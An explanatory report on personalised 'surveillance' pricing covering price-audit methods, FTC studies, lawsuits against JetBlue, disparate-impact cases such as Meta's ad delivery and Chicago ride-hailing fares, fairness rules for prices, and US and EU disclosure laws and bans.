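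In 2025 Consumer Reports published an investigation based on profiles that Kroger shoppers had obtained under state privacy laws. The profiles included guesses about income, education and other traits, some of them wrong. Kroger gives customers different coupons, so two people can see the same price on the shelf and pay different amounts at the till. Outsiders do not know whether Kroger chooses coupons by estimating how large a discount each customer needs to buy, or just sends cat owners coupons for cat food.

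Target's denial also leaves room for personal discounts. According to Durbin, Target says it does not use people's data to charge them more because of "who they are, where they live or when they shop". A shop could keep that promise and still send coupons to its most price-sensitive customers. Walmart's denial is broader, as the company says it does not use income, shopping history or willingness to pay to set prices.

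### How to audit a price

Random price tests are a main reason outsiders struggle to prove that prices are personalised. In 2000 an Amazon customer deleted the cookies that identified him to the site and saw the price of a DVD fall from $26.24 to $22.74. Many people concluded that Amazon was charging regular customers more. Amazon said it had been testing discounts at random, and refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10 each. Both explanations fit what the customer saw, because deleting cookies can also move someone into a different test group.

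A paired-account audit can separate the two explanations:

1. The auditor sets up two identical accounts, with the same kind of device, location and history, and looks up the same product on both at the same moment. Any difference must come from random tests, or from a price change that has reached one account before the other.
2. The auditor then sets up pairs that differ in one respect. One account might have a history of buying luxury goods, for example, and the other a history of buying bargains.
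3. The auditor repeats both steps with many new accounts. Checking the same two accounts again and again is not enough, because a shop may keep an account in one test group for weeks.
4. If the mismatched pairs see different prices much more often than the identical pairs, and usually in the same direction, the shop is probably using the history or something closely linked to it.

Suppose an auditor finds that identical accounts see different prices in 10 of 100 pairs. If the figure is 12 of 100 for accounts with different shopping histories, the difference could easily be chance. Chance would not plausibly explain a figure of 60, with the account that has a history of luxury shopping nearly always seeing the higher price.

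Aniko Hannák and colleagues at Northeastern University used a similar method in 2014 to study 16 shopping and travel sites. They asked 300 people to run searches and sent the same requests at the same time from control browsers with no history. Nine of the sites showed different prices or products to different users. The reasons they could identify were mostly simple. Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave members an average of $12 a night off some hotels, while Expedia and Hotels.com divided visitors at random and showed some groups more expensive hotels.

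The Instacart study tested real customers because fake accounts lack the years of purchases that a shop might use to set prices. But the researchers could not change one trait at a time, as they could with fake accounts. Neither real customers nor fake accounts work well for studying coupons sent privately by email, and neither would detect sticky targeting, because every account sees the same price at the same moment. An audit also cannot show why a trait affects the price. To learn whether a company has estimated someone's willingness to pay, an investigator usually needs its internal records.

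### The FTC's study of pricing tools

The FTC can demand such records from companies even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In July 2024 it sent orders to eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to other businesses. The FTC (2025) published its staff's first findings the following January, based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics.

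The staff found three main kinds of tool: those that recommend prices, those that sort customers into segments, and those that decide which products a shopper sees first. The tools can use a shopper's location, past purchases, abandoned baskets and mouse movements. Some can offer a personal price or discount based on an estimate of how sensitive the customer is to price. The six companies had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothes shops and online casinos. Several of the companies claimed that their tools raised revenue by 2% to 5%, and several claimed margin increases of 1% to 4%.

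A pharmacy could, for example, leave regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway, and send discount codes to occasional customers who might otherwise stop coming. Uplift modelling uses the same reasoning. In another example, a shop infers from a request for fast delivery of infant formula that a parent is in a hurry and less concerned about price.

All the examples in the findings, including these two, are hypothetical. To protect trade secrets, the FTC must aggregate or anonymise what it learns in such studies before publishing it. The staff did not name any shop that had charged a particular customer more, or measure any effect on prices. Some of the companies also objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. The findings are therefore good evidence of what businesses can buy, but provide little information about how they use it.

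Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices". She went further than the staff, who had described what the tools could do but not how often retailers used them to set prices for individuals.

The commissioners had voted unanimously to begin the study but split three to two over publishing the findings, three days before Donald Trump took office. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accused the majority of rushing the findings out to meet a political deadline and criticised the use of hypothetical cases "rather than robust factual findings". The law firm BCLP notes in *Will This Be on the Exam* that the staff had redacted the internal documents they cited, which made the findings hard to check.

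Trump then made Ferguson chair. Within days the FTC had withdrawn its request for public comments, which had been due to stay open until April, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). Ferguson later closed the study and said he would not release the full findings. His complaint about the evidence was largely right, but closing the study ended the chance to improve that evidence.

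### The orders to nine companies

On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) began a second study, this time of companies that set prices themselves. It sent orders to Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the agency now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the first study.

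The companies must give the FTC enough information to judge whether prices for the same product vary from person to person because of personal data or loyalty scheme membership. The ride-hailing and delivery companies must also describe the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set workers' pay. The FTC suspects that some may offer a driver less after learning what that driver has accepted before, which would be personalised pricing applied to wages.

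The orders are part of a market study, which needs no law-enforcement purpose, according to James (2026) in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. They do not accuse any of the nine companies of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days to reply, so the first answers are due around mid-December 2026. If a company refuses, the FTC can go to court. The FTC has given no date for publishing results. It had also proposed a policy on disclosing personalised prices in August.

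Delta, JetBlue and Instacart have denied using personal data to set individual prices. The FTC's orders could test those denials far better than more screenshots could, if the agency asks for the data that go into the pricing software and not just a description of the software.

### The lawsuits against JetBlue

Private lawsuits can also force companies to disclose internal records, if a case gets far enough. The first prominent one followed a complaint on X on 18 April 2026, in which a customer said a JetBlue fare had risen by $230 in a day while he was trying to book a trip to a funeral. An official JetBlue account advised him to clear his cookies or use a private browsing window. JetBlue deleted its reply, but four days later a customer called Phillips filed a proposed class action in New York.

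According to Mayer Brown's *New Class Action Targets “Surveillance Pricing”* (2026), the complaint treats the post as an admission that JetBlue uses browsing data to set fares. The airline called the post an error and said its fares depend on demand and available seats. The post is weak evidence, because whoever wrote it may have been repeating common travel advice. A $230 jump is also consistent with ordinary dynamic pricing.

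Phillips concedes in the complaint that "surveillance pricing is not illegal in the United States", and instead challenges how JetBlue allegedly collected the data. Phillips says the airline let outside companies track its website visitors without proper consent, violating New York consumer law and a federal law against intercepting communications. One of those companies is PROS, whose documents FTC staff had read for their 2025 findings. If Phillips wins on the interception claim alone, the court may never have to decide whether anyone's fare depended on their data.

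A second customer sued JetBlue on 1 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Surveillance Pricing*. By early July, the court had not certified a class in the Phillips case and the parties had not settled, according to Levine's *JetBlue Surveillance Pricing Class Action Lawsuit (2026)*.

Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* describes another proposed class action from 2026, in which plaintiffs claim that Delta, United, JetBlue and other airlines kept fares high by sharing information about their dynamic pricing through a common data hub. The case is not about personalised pricing, since the alleged harm would affect passengers even if every airline charged all its customers the same fare. Faegre Drinker notes that many earlier antitrust cases over pricing algorithms failed because the plaintiffs could not prove that the companies had shared data, though one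 recently led to a large settlement.

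## When a personalised price or offer discriminates

Economists call student tickets price discrimination, and hardly anyone objects to them. In law, discrimination means putting people at a disadvantage because of a protected trait such as race, sex, religion or disability. In most recorded pricing cases, nobody knows whether one protected group paid more than another. Where researchers could check, they found several gaps by race, age or sex, usually without evidence that anyone intended them.

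### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A landlord who quotes Black applicants a higher rent does this, and so does a seller whose pricing model uses race as an input. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others, whatever its author intended. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about employment tests that kept out Black workers. A company can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a genuine business need.

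American law bans unintended discrimination, known as disparate impact, in housing and employment, but rarely in ordinary retail. A shop that unintentionally charges one ethnic group more is generally within the law, the lawyer Andrew Selbst told ProPublica in 2015. Federal enforcement has weakened since then because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority.

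European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, but its rules on race cover goods and services in general. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that this could be ethnic discrimination, even though the company treated everyone in the district alike. Customers could make the same argument against a price based on postcode.

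Whether a personalised price or offer is morally wrong is a separate question from whether it is illegal. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has argued that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that it can also be wrong to compound an earlier injustice. On the second view, a shop that charges more in a district where past segregation left few competitors does something objectionable even if its owners have never considered who lives there, though someone who thinks only intention matters would disagree.

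### How a neutral model can charge one group more

Suppose an online shop sells to 1,000 people from group X and 1,000 from group Y. Its model uses each customer's postcode but not their ethnicity. The shop learns from the model that customers in the north of the city are less sensitive to price, because they have fewer shops nearby, so it charges them 12 francs instead of 10.

| | Group X | Group Y |
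|---|---|---|
| Customers in the North, who see 12 francs | 800 | 200 |
| Customers in the South, who see 10 francs | 200 | 800 |
| Average price | 11.60 | 10.40 |

People in group X are four times as likely as people in group Y to see the higher price, even though neighbours see the same price whatever their ethnicity. Postcode is a proxy, a neutral fact that partly reveals a protected trait. The effects of several proxies can add up. If the shop charges owners of expensive phones one franc more, and 60% of group X own one compared with 40% of group Y, the gap between the two groups' average prices grows from 1.20 francs to 1.40.

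### Tutoring prices and Asian neighbourhoods

The Princeton Review, an American company that prepares students for university entrance tests, asked visitors to its website for their postcode before quoting a price for online tutoring. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin (2015) collected the price of the company's most expensive package, 24 hours of tutoring, for every US postcode and compared the prices with census data for 26,892 postcode areas. The package cost between $6,600 and $8,400, depending on the postcode.

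Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live in an area with one of the higher prices. Income explains part of this, since people in high-income areas were about twice as likely to see a higher price. But when the journalists divided areas by income, Asian residents were still 2.2 times as likely as others to be in a higher-priced area among areas below the national median income, and 1.4 times as likely among areas above it. The site quoted its top price in one postcode in Flushing, New York, where 70.5% of residents are Asian and the median household income was only $41,884.

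The company replied that it charged the same price throughout New York City, and that its prices reflected local costs and competition. Although it sold the tutoring as an online service, it said tutors usually lived near their students. This explanation is plausible because many Asian Americans live in expensive cities where tutors cost more. Comparing the price in each region with what tutors there earned would have tested it. The study also covers quoted prices rather than sales, and the pricing regions were huge, some spanning several states. The study is good evidence of disparate impact in the everyday sense, but not that the company used a model to estimate what individuals would pay.

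### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft to publish anonymised data on their trips. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) analysed about 68 million of these trips from November 2018 to September 2019. It calculated the average fare per mile in each of 1,159 census tracts, which are areas of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, and compared fares between tracts with different kinds of residents.

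Fares per mile were 0.32 standard deviations higher for trips that ended in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, and 0.28 higher for trips that ended in poorer neighbourhoods. These are small to moderate differences. If fares follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.32 means that a randomly chosen neighbourhood with more non-white residents would have higher fares than a randomly chosen one with fewer about 59% of the time. The difference by age was larger, with fares 0.69 standard deviations higher in neighbourhoods with younger residents.

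High demand may explain the higher fares in younger neighbourhoods, where people took many trips, but it fits less well in non-white and poorer neighbourhoods, where they took fewer. However, the data list only completed trips, not requests, and surge pricing depends on demand relative to the number of drivers. If drivers avoid an area, fares can rise there even when few people ask for a ride. Pandey and Caliskan suggest this as one explanation, along with slower journeys and bonuses that draw drivers to other parts of the city. They could not test it without the companies' data on drivers.

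Taxi fares, which follow a fixed tariff, showed no significant link with the share of non-white residents, which suggests that the gap comes from how the apps set prices. Even if a shortage of drivers explained the disparate impact, the impact would remain. People in neighbourhoods that drivers avoid pay more through no choice of their own, and if drivers stay away out of prejudice, passengers pay more because of that prejudice. The data contain nothing about individual riders, so the study cannot show that a Black passenger paid more than a white one for the same trip. It describes dynamic pricing with unequal effects, which can arise without personal profiles.

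### Tinder's prices for people over 30

The dating app Tinder based its prices directly on a protected trait, age. It charged Californians aged 30 and over $19.99 a month for its paid version, while younger users could pay as little as $9.99. Tinder argued in its defence that younger people had less money to spend.

In 2018 a California appeals court ruled that a generalisation about age and income could not justify Tinder's age-based price difference under the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bans arbitrary discrimination by businesses. Many people over 30 earn less than many younger people, and a company that wants to help customers with little money can offer a discount based on income. The ruling reversed the dismissal of a lawsuit, so it did not settle what, if anything, Tinder owed. A federal appeals court later threw out a settlement in a related case twice, the first time partly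 because the trial judge had underrated the strength of the customers' claims.

The court's reasoning bears directly on group-based prediction, because accuracy was no defence. Tinder's generalisation may well have been accurate on average, and a pricing model with age as an input would probably have found the same pattern. In Europe the dispute was mainly about secrecy, and in 2024 Tinder promised EU authorities that it would tell users when a discount was personalised.

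### Job and housing advertisements

A person can also lose out by never seeing an offer. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers choose to exclude African Americans from their audience. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, examined whether Facebook's own system would produce unequal audiences even when the advertiser had not asked for them.

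Researchers bought real advertisements and gave each set the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and advertisements for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. The racial make-up of the audience also varied markedly between housing advertisements.

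Users' clicks alone could not explain this, because the differences appeared as soon as the advertisements started running. To find the cause, the team made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the "masculine" squares to more men, as it had with the visible pictures. Its software was evidently classifying the images and predicting who would be interested. Advertisements with small daily budgets also reached a higher share of men, probably because women cost more to reach.

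Advertisers usually want their advertisements shown to the people a system predicts will respond. But if the system predicts that mostly men will respond to an advertisement for a lumber job, a woman who would have applied may never learn about it.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta for discrimination in housing advertisements and announced a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta had designed algorithms that relied on protected traits (disparate treatment) and that the results differed between groups (disparate impact). Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

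The system compares two audiences. One consists of everybody who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms, weighted by how many they saw. The other consists of the people who have actually seen this advertisement, again weighted by the number of times. The gap between them is:

variance = ½ Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the actual audience|

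If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 0.1, or 10%. This is not variance in the statistical sense. Users report their own gender, but Meta has to estimate race from surname and postcode.

To close a gap, the VRS changes the advertiser's bids in Meta's auctions, which rank the competing advertisements by this score:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

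If too few men have seen an advertisement, the VRS is meant to raise the bid for users who would help to correct this and lower it for others. It does not receive the user's gender or race. Instead, a model trained on past deliveries uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap to determine whether to adjust the bid up or down. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who work for Meta, report in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that the system significantly reduced the gaps in live tests.

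The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a given gap. The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's figures in two reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024). The table covers advertisements that Meta showed more than 1,000 times.

| Gap | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
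| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and did not run its own advertisements. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as hair care, golf and university courses. They switched on the VRS for one advertisement in each pair by labelling it as a housing advertisement. Each advertisement targeted 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex.

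The VRS worked as intended on race, reducing the gap from more than 10% to less than 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and usually to less than 5%. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average result of the advertisements with the VRS, which makes those advertisements look somewhat closer to the target than they may have been. There was little to correct on sex, since the gap without the VRS was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

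But the advertisements with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with the hair-care advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less. Economists and philosophers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement. It measures how often Meta shows an advertisement, not how many people see it, so showing an advertisement for a flat once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. The settlement also gives every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so Meta could in principle meet the 81% target by correcting only the smaller ones, leaving most showings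 uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this.

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit advertisements, apparently in a weaker form. Of the people the hair-care advertisement reached, 60% to 65% were Black without the VRS, 55% to 60% with the job or credit label, and 43% to 44% with the housing label. This test used only one advertisement and three audiences.

The Justice Department announced in 2023 that the court would oversee the settlement until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended that oversight, Meta is now free to weaken the system or switch it off.

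### Fairness rules for prices

A rule for fair prices has to specify what should be equal. In 2022 Maxime Cohen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei compared several definitions of fairness, including the same price for each group, the same share of each group buying, and the same average consumer surplus. They proved that even in simple cases a seller generally cannot satisfy more than one at once.

To see why, suppose a product costs 2 francs to make and a seller offers it to two groups of 100 people each. The most that people would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 10 francs in group 1 and from 0 to 4 francs in group 2. Under each rule, the seller charges the most profitable prices allowed.

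| | No rule | Same price | Same share buys | Same surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price for group 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.43 | 7.21 |
| Price for group 2 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 2.57 | 2.24 |
| Buyers in group 1 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| Buyers in group 2 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 44 |
| Surplus of group 1 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 39 |
| Surplus of group 2 | 13 | 0 | 26 | 39 |
| Seller's profit | 185 | 160 | 179 | 156 |
| Total welfare | 278 | 240 | 268 | 234 |

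If the seller must charge everybody the same price, it stops selling to group 2 and nobody gains. Under a milder rule that only requires the two prices to be within 2 francs of each other, it charges 5.29 and 3.29, and total welfare rises to 295, although group 2 pays slightly more than with no rule. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei likewise found, in their model with straight-line demand curves, that making prices a little more equal raises welfare but making them too equal can lower it. In that model, requiring equal access or equal surplus always lowers welfare.

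Lower total welfare isn't a decisive objection, since a society may accept a smaller total to get more of a vaccine to poor people. The case for a rule also depends on why group 1 would pay more. If its members are richer, few people will mind that they pay double. If they have no other shop within reach, the case is much stronger, even though the numbers in the table are the same.

Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou argued in 2021 that the right goal depends on the product. People who buy vaccines also protect others, so personalised subsidies may increase both access and welfare and make better use of the budget. Kallus and Zhou concentrated on measures that need only prices and purchases, because nobody can observe what a product is worth to each person. This is a serious practical problem for any rule about equal surplus, because a regulator could check compliance only by trusting somebody's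 demand model.

Published tests of pricing rules meant to reduce discrimination mostly use past data or simulations. *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Ride-Hailing Pricing* (2023), for example, combines Chicago trips with census data and proposes a way of setting fares that reduces disparate impact. No ride-hailing company is known to have tried it on passengers.

### Does it help to delete ethnicity from the data?

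Deleting a protected trait prevents the most direct form of disparate treatment. It would have stopped Tinder's age-based prices, until a model used another sign of age. It does little to reduce disparate impact, because proxies for the trait remain. Meta's developer documentation, *Ads and Commerce*, describes settings for housing, job and finance advertisements that include all genders and generally fix the age range at 18 to 65 and over. But Ali and colleagues did not target by gender either, and their audiences were still very unequal.

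Deleting the trait can even hurt the group it is meant to protect. In the earlier example of the shop with customers in the North and South, suppose that only group Y's members in the North are insensitive to price. If its model included everyone's ethnicity, the shop would charge them 12 francs and everybody else 10. Without that information, it might charge everyone in the North 10.40, the average for the area. Group X's average price then rises from 10 francs to 10.32, while group Y's falls from 10.40 to 10.08. The shop could avoid this by using ethnicity to set prices, but that would be disparate treatment.

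Deleting the proxies for ethnicity as well is seldom practical. Postcode, phone and purchase history can each reveal something about ethnicity, but they also make the predictions useful. In the ZipRecruiter simulations, customers as a whole were worse off when some inputs were banned than when more were allowed.

A more promising approach is to keep protected traits out of the pricing model but use them to check its results. Spivack recommends that companies rigorously test their pricing algorithms and data for bias. A shop that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity cannot test for ethnic bias directly, and many customers would not want it to start collecting that information. It could estimate ethnicity from surnames and postcodes, as Meta does, but such estimates are often wrong for individuals. Meta assigns a person to a group only if the estimated probability is above 50%. Raising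 that threshold would make the classifications more accurate but leave more people out of the test.

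## Laws on personalised pricing

Anti-discrimination law applies to a price only if the price puts people with a protected trait at a disadvantage. A shop that charges a customer more because she seems to be in a hurry usually doesn't break that law, so lawmakers have begun to write separate laws for personalised pricing. The European Union and New York State require sellers to tell customers when a price is personalised, and several American states and cities have passed bans. China forbids "unreasonable" price differences between customers, and Britain forbids insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones.

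### New York's required sentence

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this sentence with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device, including purchase histories and phone locations. The act exempts insurers, many financial companies and discounts for existing subscribers. Ride-hailing companies may also use a passenger's location to calculate distance and journey time without giving notice.

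The state's attorney general enforces the act. She must first write to the business and give it time to comply. After that, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

The notice doesn't show whether the customer is paying more or less than other people. Someone with a 20% coupon and someone whose price has gone up by 20% would see the same words.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued before the act took effect, arguing that the state was violating the First Amendment by forcing shops to display a misleading message. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October 2025. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), he applied the lenient test that American courts use when a law makes businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". He reasoned that the message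 is true whenever the act requires it, and that shops can still add that they think the practice benefits their customers.

The National Retail Federation (NRF) appealed, arguing in *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) that a true sentence can still mislead. It says shoppers may assume that the algorithm has found the most they would pay, although NRF members generally use data to offer discounts. Shoppers may also take "personal data" to mean medical records, when the shop knows only what they have bought there before. In February 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief asking the appeals court to uphold the act.

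The NRF suggests the state could instead require a notice only when a seller uses certain kinds of data to raise a price. That notice would tell shoppers more, but someone would have to decide what counts as a raised price when a shop sets a high list price and sends most customers a coupon.

### What buyers would learn in Europe and under the FTC's proposal

Since 28 May 2022, EU consumer law has required sellers to tell buyers before an online, phone or doorstep purchase if the price was personalised using automated decision-making. The duty comes from a 2019 directive, whose preamble excludes dynamic pricing. The duty does not cover shop purchases or passenger transport, so airlines need not comply. Sellers also don't have to explain how they personalised the price.

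The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (19 August 2026) says that a seller should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data used. Telling a customer that a price is "specially selected" would probably be misleading. It would probably be enough to say, accurately and prominently, that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases from the same shop through the same account.

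| | EU consumer law | New York's 2025 act | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | Online, phone and doorstep, with exceptions | Most sales to consumers in New York | Those where buyers reasonably expect one price for all |
| Seller must disclose that the price is personalised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seller must disclose the basis | No | No | Yes |
| Seller must disclose the types of data | No | No | Yes |
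| Status | In force since May 2022 | In force since November 2025 | No final version found by mid-November 2026 |

The FTC cannot ban personalised pricing outright, so it relies on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive conduct. A hidden personal price can deceive people who reasonably believe that everyone sees the same price, as on a supermarket shelf. It may also be unfair, because people who don't know about a higher price cannot avoid it by, for example, using a private browsing window or trying another shop.

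The FTC's argument depends on what buyers expect, so its proposal treats markets differently. Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) notes that the proposal distinguishes ordinary retail from markets such as insurance and credit, where individual prices are established or inherent. Relying on buyers' expectations gives shops an incentive to personalise prices, because if enough of them do, customers may come to expect it and the case for requiring disclosure weakens.

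The proposal would not bind anyone, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law. Public comments closed on 18 September. The anoni.net community's *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) reports finding no final version by 14 November. The FTC has declined, for now, to say whether a personalised price can be unfair even when the seller discloses everything.

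If the FTC adopts the statement, its main effect may be to deter sellers from personalising prices, since few delivery companies would want to tell a customer that she is paying more because she seems unable to leave her home.

### Do price notices work?

No published study seems to have measured how New York's notice affected shoppers or prices in its first year. Researchers could compare the same retailers' prices in New York and in neighbouring states, before and after November 2025. If personalised pricing became less common in New York but not elsewhere, the notice would be the likely cause.

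Uber began showing the notice to riders in New York but said that its fares depended only on geography and demand. If companies display the notice whenever they are unsure whether the act applies, customers can't tell which companies estimate an individual's willingness to pay, and they may learn to ignore the notice.

In 2021 the OECD reported a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile in which notices about personalised prices did little to help people recognise those prices and had little effect on what they bought. But people may object to personalised pricing when they do understand it. A 2020 study by Anna Priester and colleagues, cited by the FTC, found that people thought it less fair to set prices for individuals using personal information than to set them for broader groups of customers.

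A notice seems to work better if it gives people a price to compare with their own, which New York's sentence does not do. In field trials published in 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested renewal letters on more than 300,000 home and motor insurance customers. Printing last year's premium next to the new one prompted 11% to 18% more people to switch insurer or negotiate. The FCA made this compulsory in 2017.

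Notices can also change what sellers do. In 2022 the Dutch consumer authority announced that the shopping platform Wish had blocked personalised prices after the authority intervened. A company that expects customers to dislike the notice may decide not to personalise prices.

### Bans in American states and cities

Most American bans started with food. *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first three state laws. The table lists these laws and two broader New York bills.

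| Place | What the law or bill bans | When it applies | Can consumers sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services using personal data to charge more for food | From 1 October 2026 | No |
| Connecticut | Personalised pricing by retailers and delivery services; other businesses must disclose it | From 1 July 2027 | No |
| New Jersey | Personalised prices for groceries and other food | From 1 August 2027 | Yes |
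| New York City (bill) | Personalised prices for most goods and services | One year after becoming law | No |
| New York State (bill) | Personalised prices for most goods and services | 180 days after becoming law | No |

Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Seattle's mayor signed a ban in October 2026. California's legislature has also considered a ban, but Smalley did not list California among the states that had one by mid-November. Lent and colleagues counted more than 50 bills pending in 26 states in August.

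Maryland's ban is narrower than the others because it covers only higher prices. A supermarket there can still use personal data to give discounts. As with the NRF's suggestion, this raises the question of what the normal price is.

New York City's council passed its bill on 12 November 2026 by 44 votes to 5, with two members absent. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the result, but on 4 December the council's *Prohibiting surveillance pricing* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting his signature. A city bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days, so this one should become law by about 12 December unless he vetoes it.

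The city's consumer agency could seek up to $1,000 for each violation. How much this deters depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a shop makes an extra $2 on each sale by personalising its prices. If each sale is a violation, a $1,000 penalty wipes out the gain as long as the city catches more than one sale in 500. If a court treated the whole pricing scheme as one violation, the penalty would be too small to matter to a large retailer. A business can avoid a penalty for a first violation by correcting it and refunding customers within 30 days, provided it has fewer than 15 locations nationwide and operates mainly from premises in the city.

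To make violations easier to detect, the city's bill requires businesses that use customer data to set prices or custom discounts to explain, on request, what data they considered and how. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had also asked the council to let consumers sue, so they could identify and respond to violations themselves.

### The One Fair Price Act

The New York State legislature passed a similar bill, the One Fair Price Act, on 4 June 2026. Smalley reported on 13 November that Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it and that its supporters feared she would weaken it. She has until 31 December to act, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

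The New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. It would ban the practice even when sellers disclose it. It would also forbid companies to collect, share or sell personal data for that purpose, so it could affect data brokers as well as shops. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, along with compensation for customers.

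The act would replace New York's required sentence. Wilson Sonsini describes it as keeping a modified disclosure duty for dynamic pricing, but the bill's text deletes the sentence and requires disclosure only for discounts. It would still allow a seller to use personal data for several kinds of discount:

- loyalty discounts for people who have chosen to join a scheme, on published terms
- discounts for groups such as veterans, teachers or pensioners, if customers identify themselves as members
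- birthday discounts, if the customer supplied the date
- discounts based only on what the customer has bought from that seller, if the seller discloses this

The seller must offer each discount to everyone who meets the published conditions. It may not combine a customer's purchase history with other personal data, such as an estimate of income. An online marketplace such as Instacart also could not generally use a customer's purchases from one independent shop to decide their discount at another, although it could give new customers of a shop a one-off discount.

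Discounts set by an individual-level choice model do not fit easily into these exceptions. Suppose a supermarket trains such a model on its own purchase records and sends each customer the smallest coupon that is likely to make them buy. The coupons depend only on purchases from that supermarket, as the fourth exception requires. But the supermarket must also publish the conditions for getting a discount, and customers cannot check whether a model predicts that they won't buy without one. A court might have to decide whether such a prediction is allowed as a condition.

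An earlier version of the act let consumers sue. In *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project criticises legislators for removing that provision before the final vote and asks the governor to restore it.

Companies may also challenge bans under the First Amendment. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that a New York law on credit card surcharges regulated speech, because it controlled how shops described their prices and not what they charged. A ban on personalised prices controls what shops charge, which should make it easier to defend, though the state bill also forbids advertising such prices. The issue is still unsettled, and Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, writes that a newer ruling from the federal court for the Southern District of New York has set up a test for laws of this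 kind.

### Price differences that China and Britain forbid

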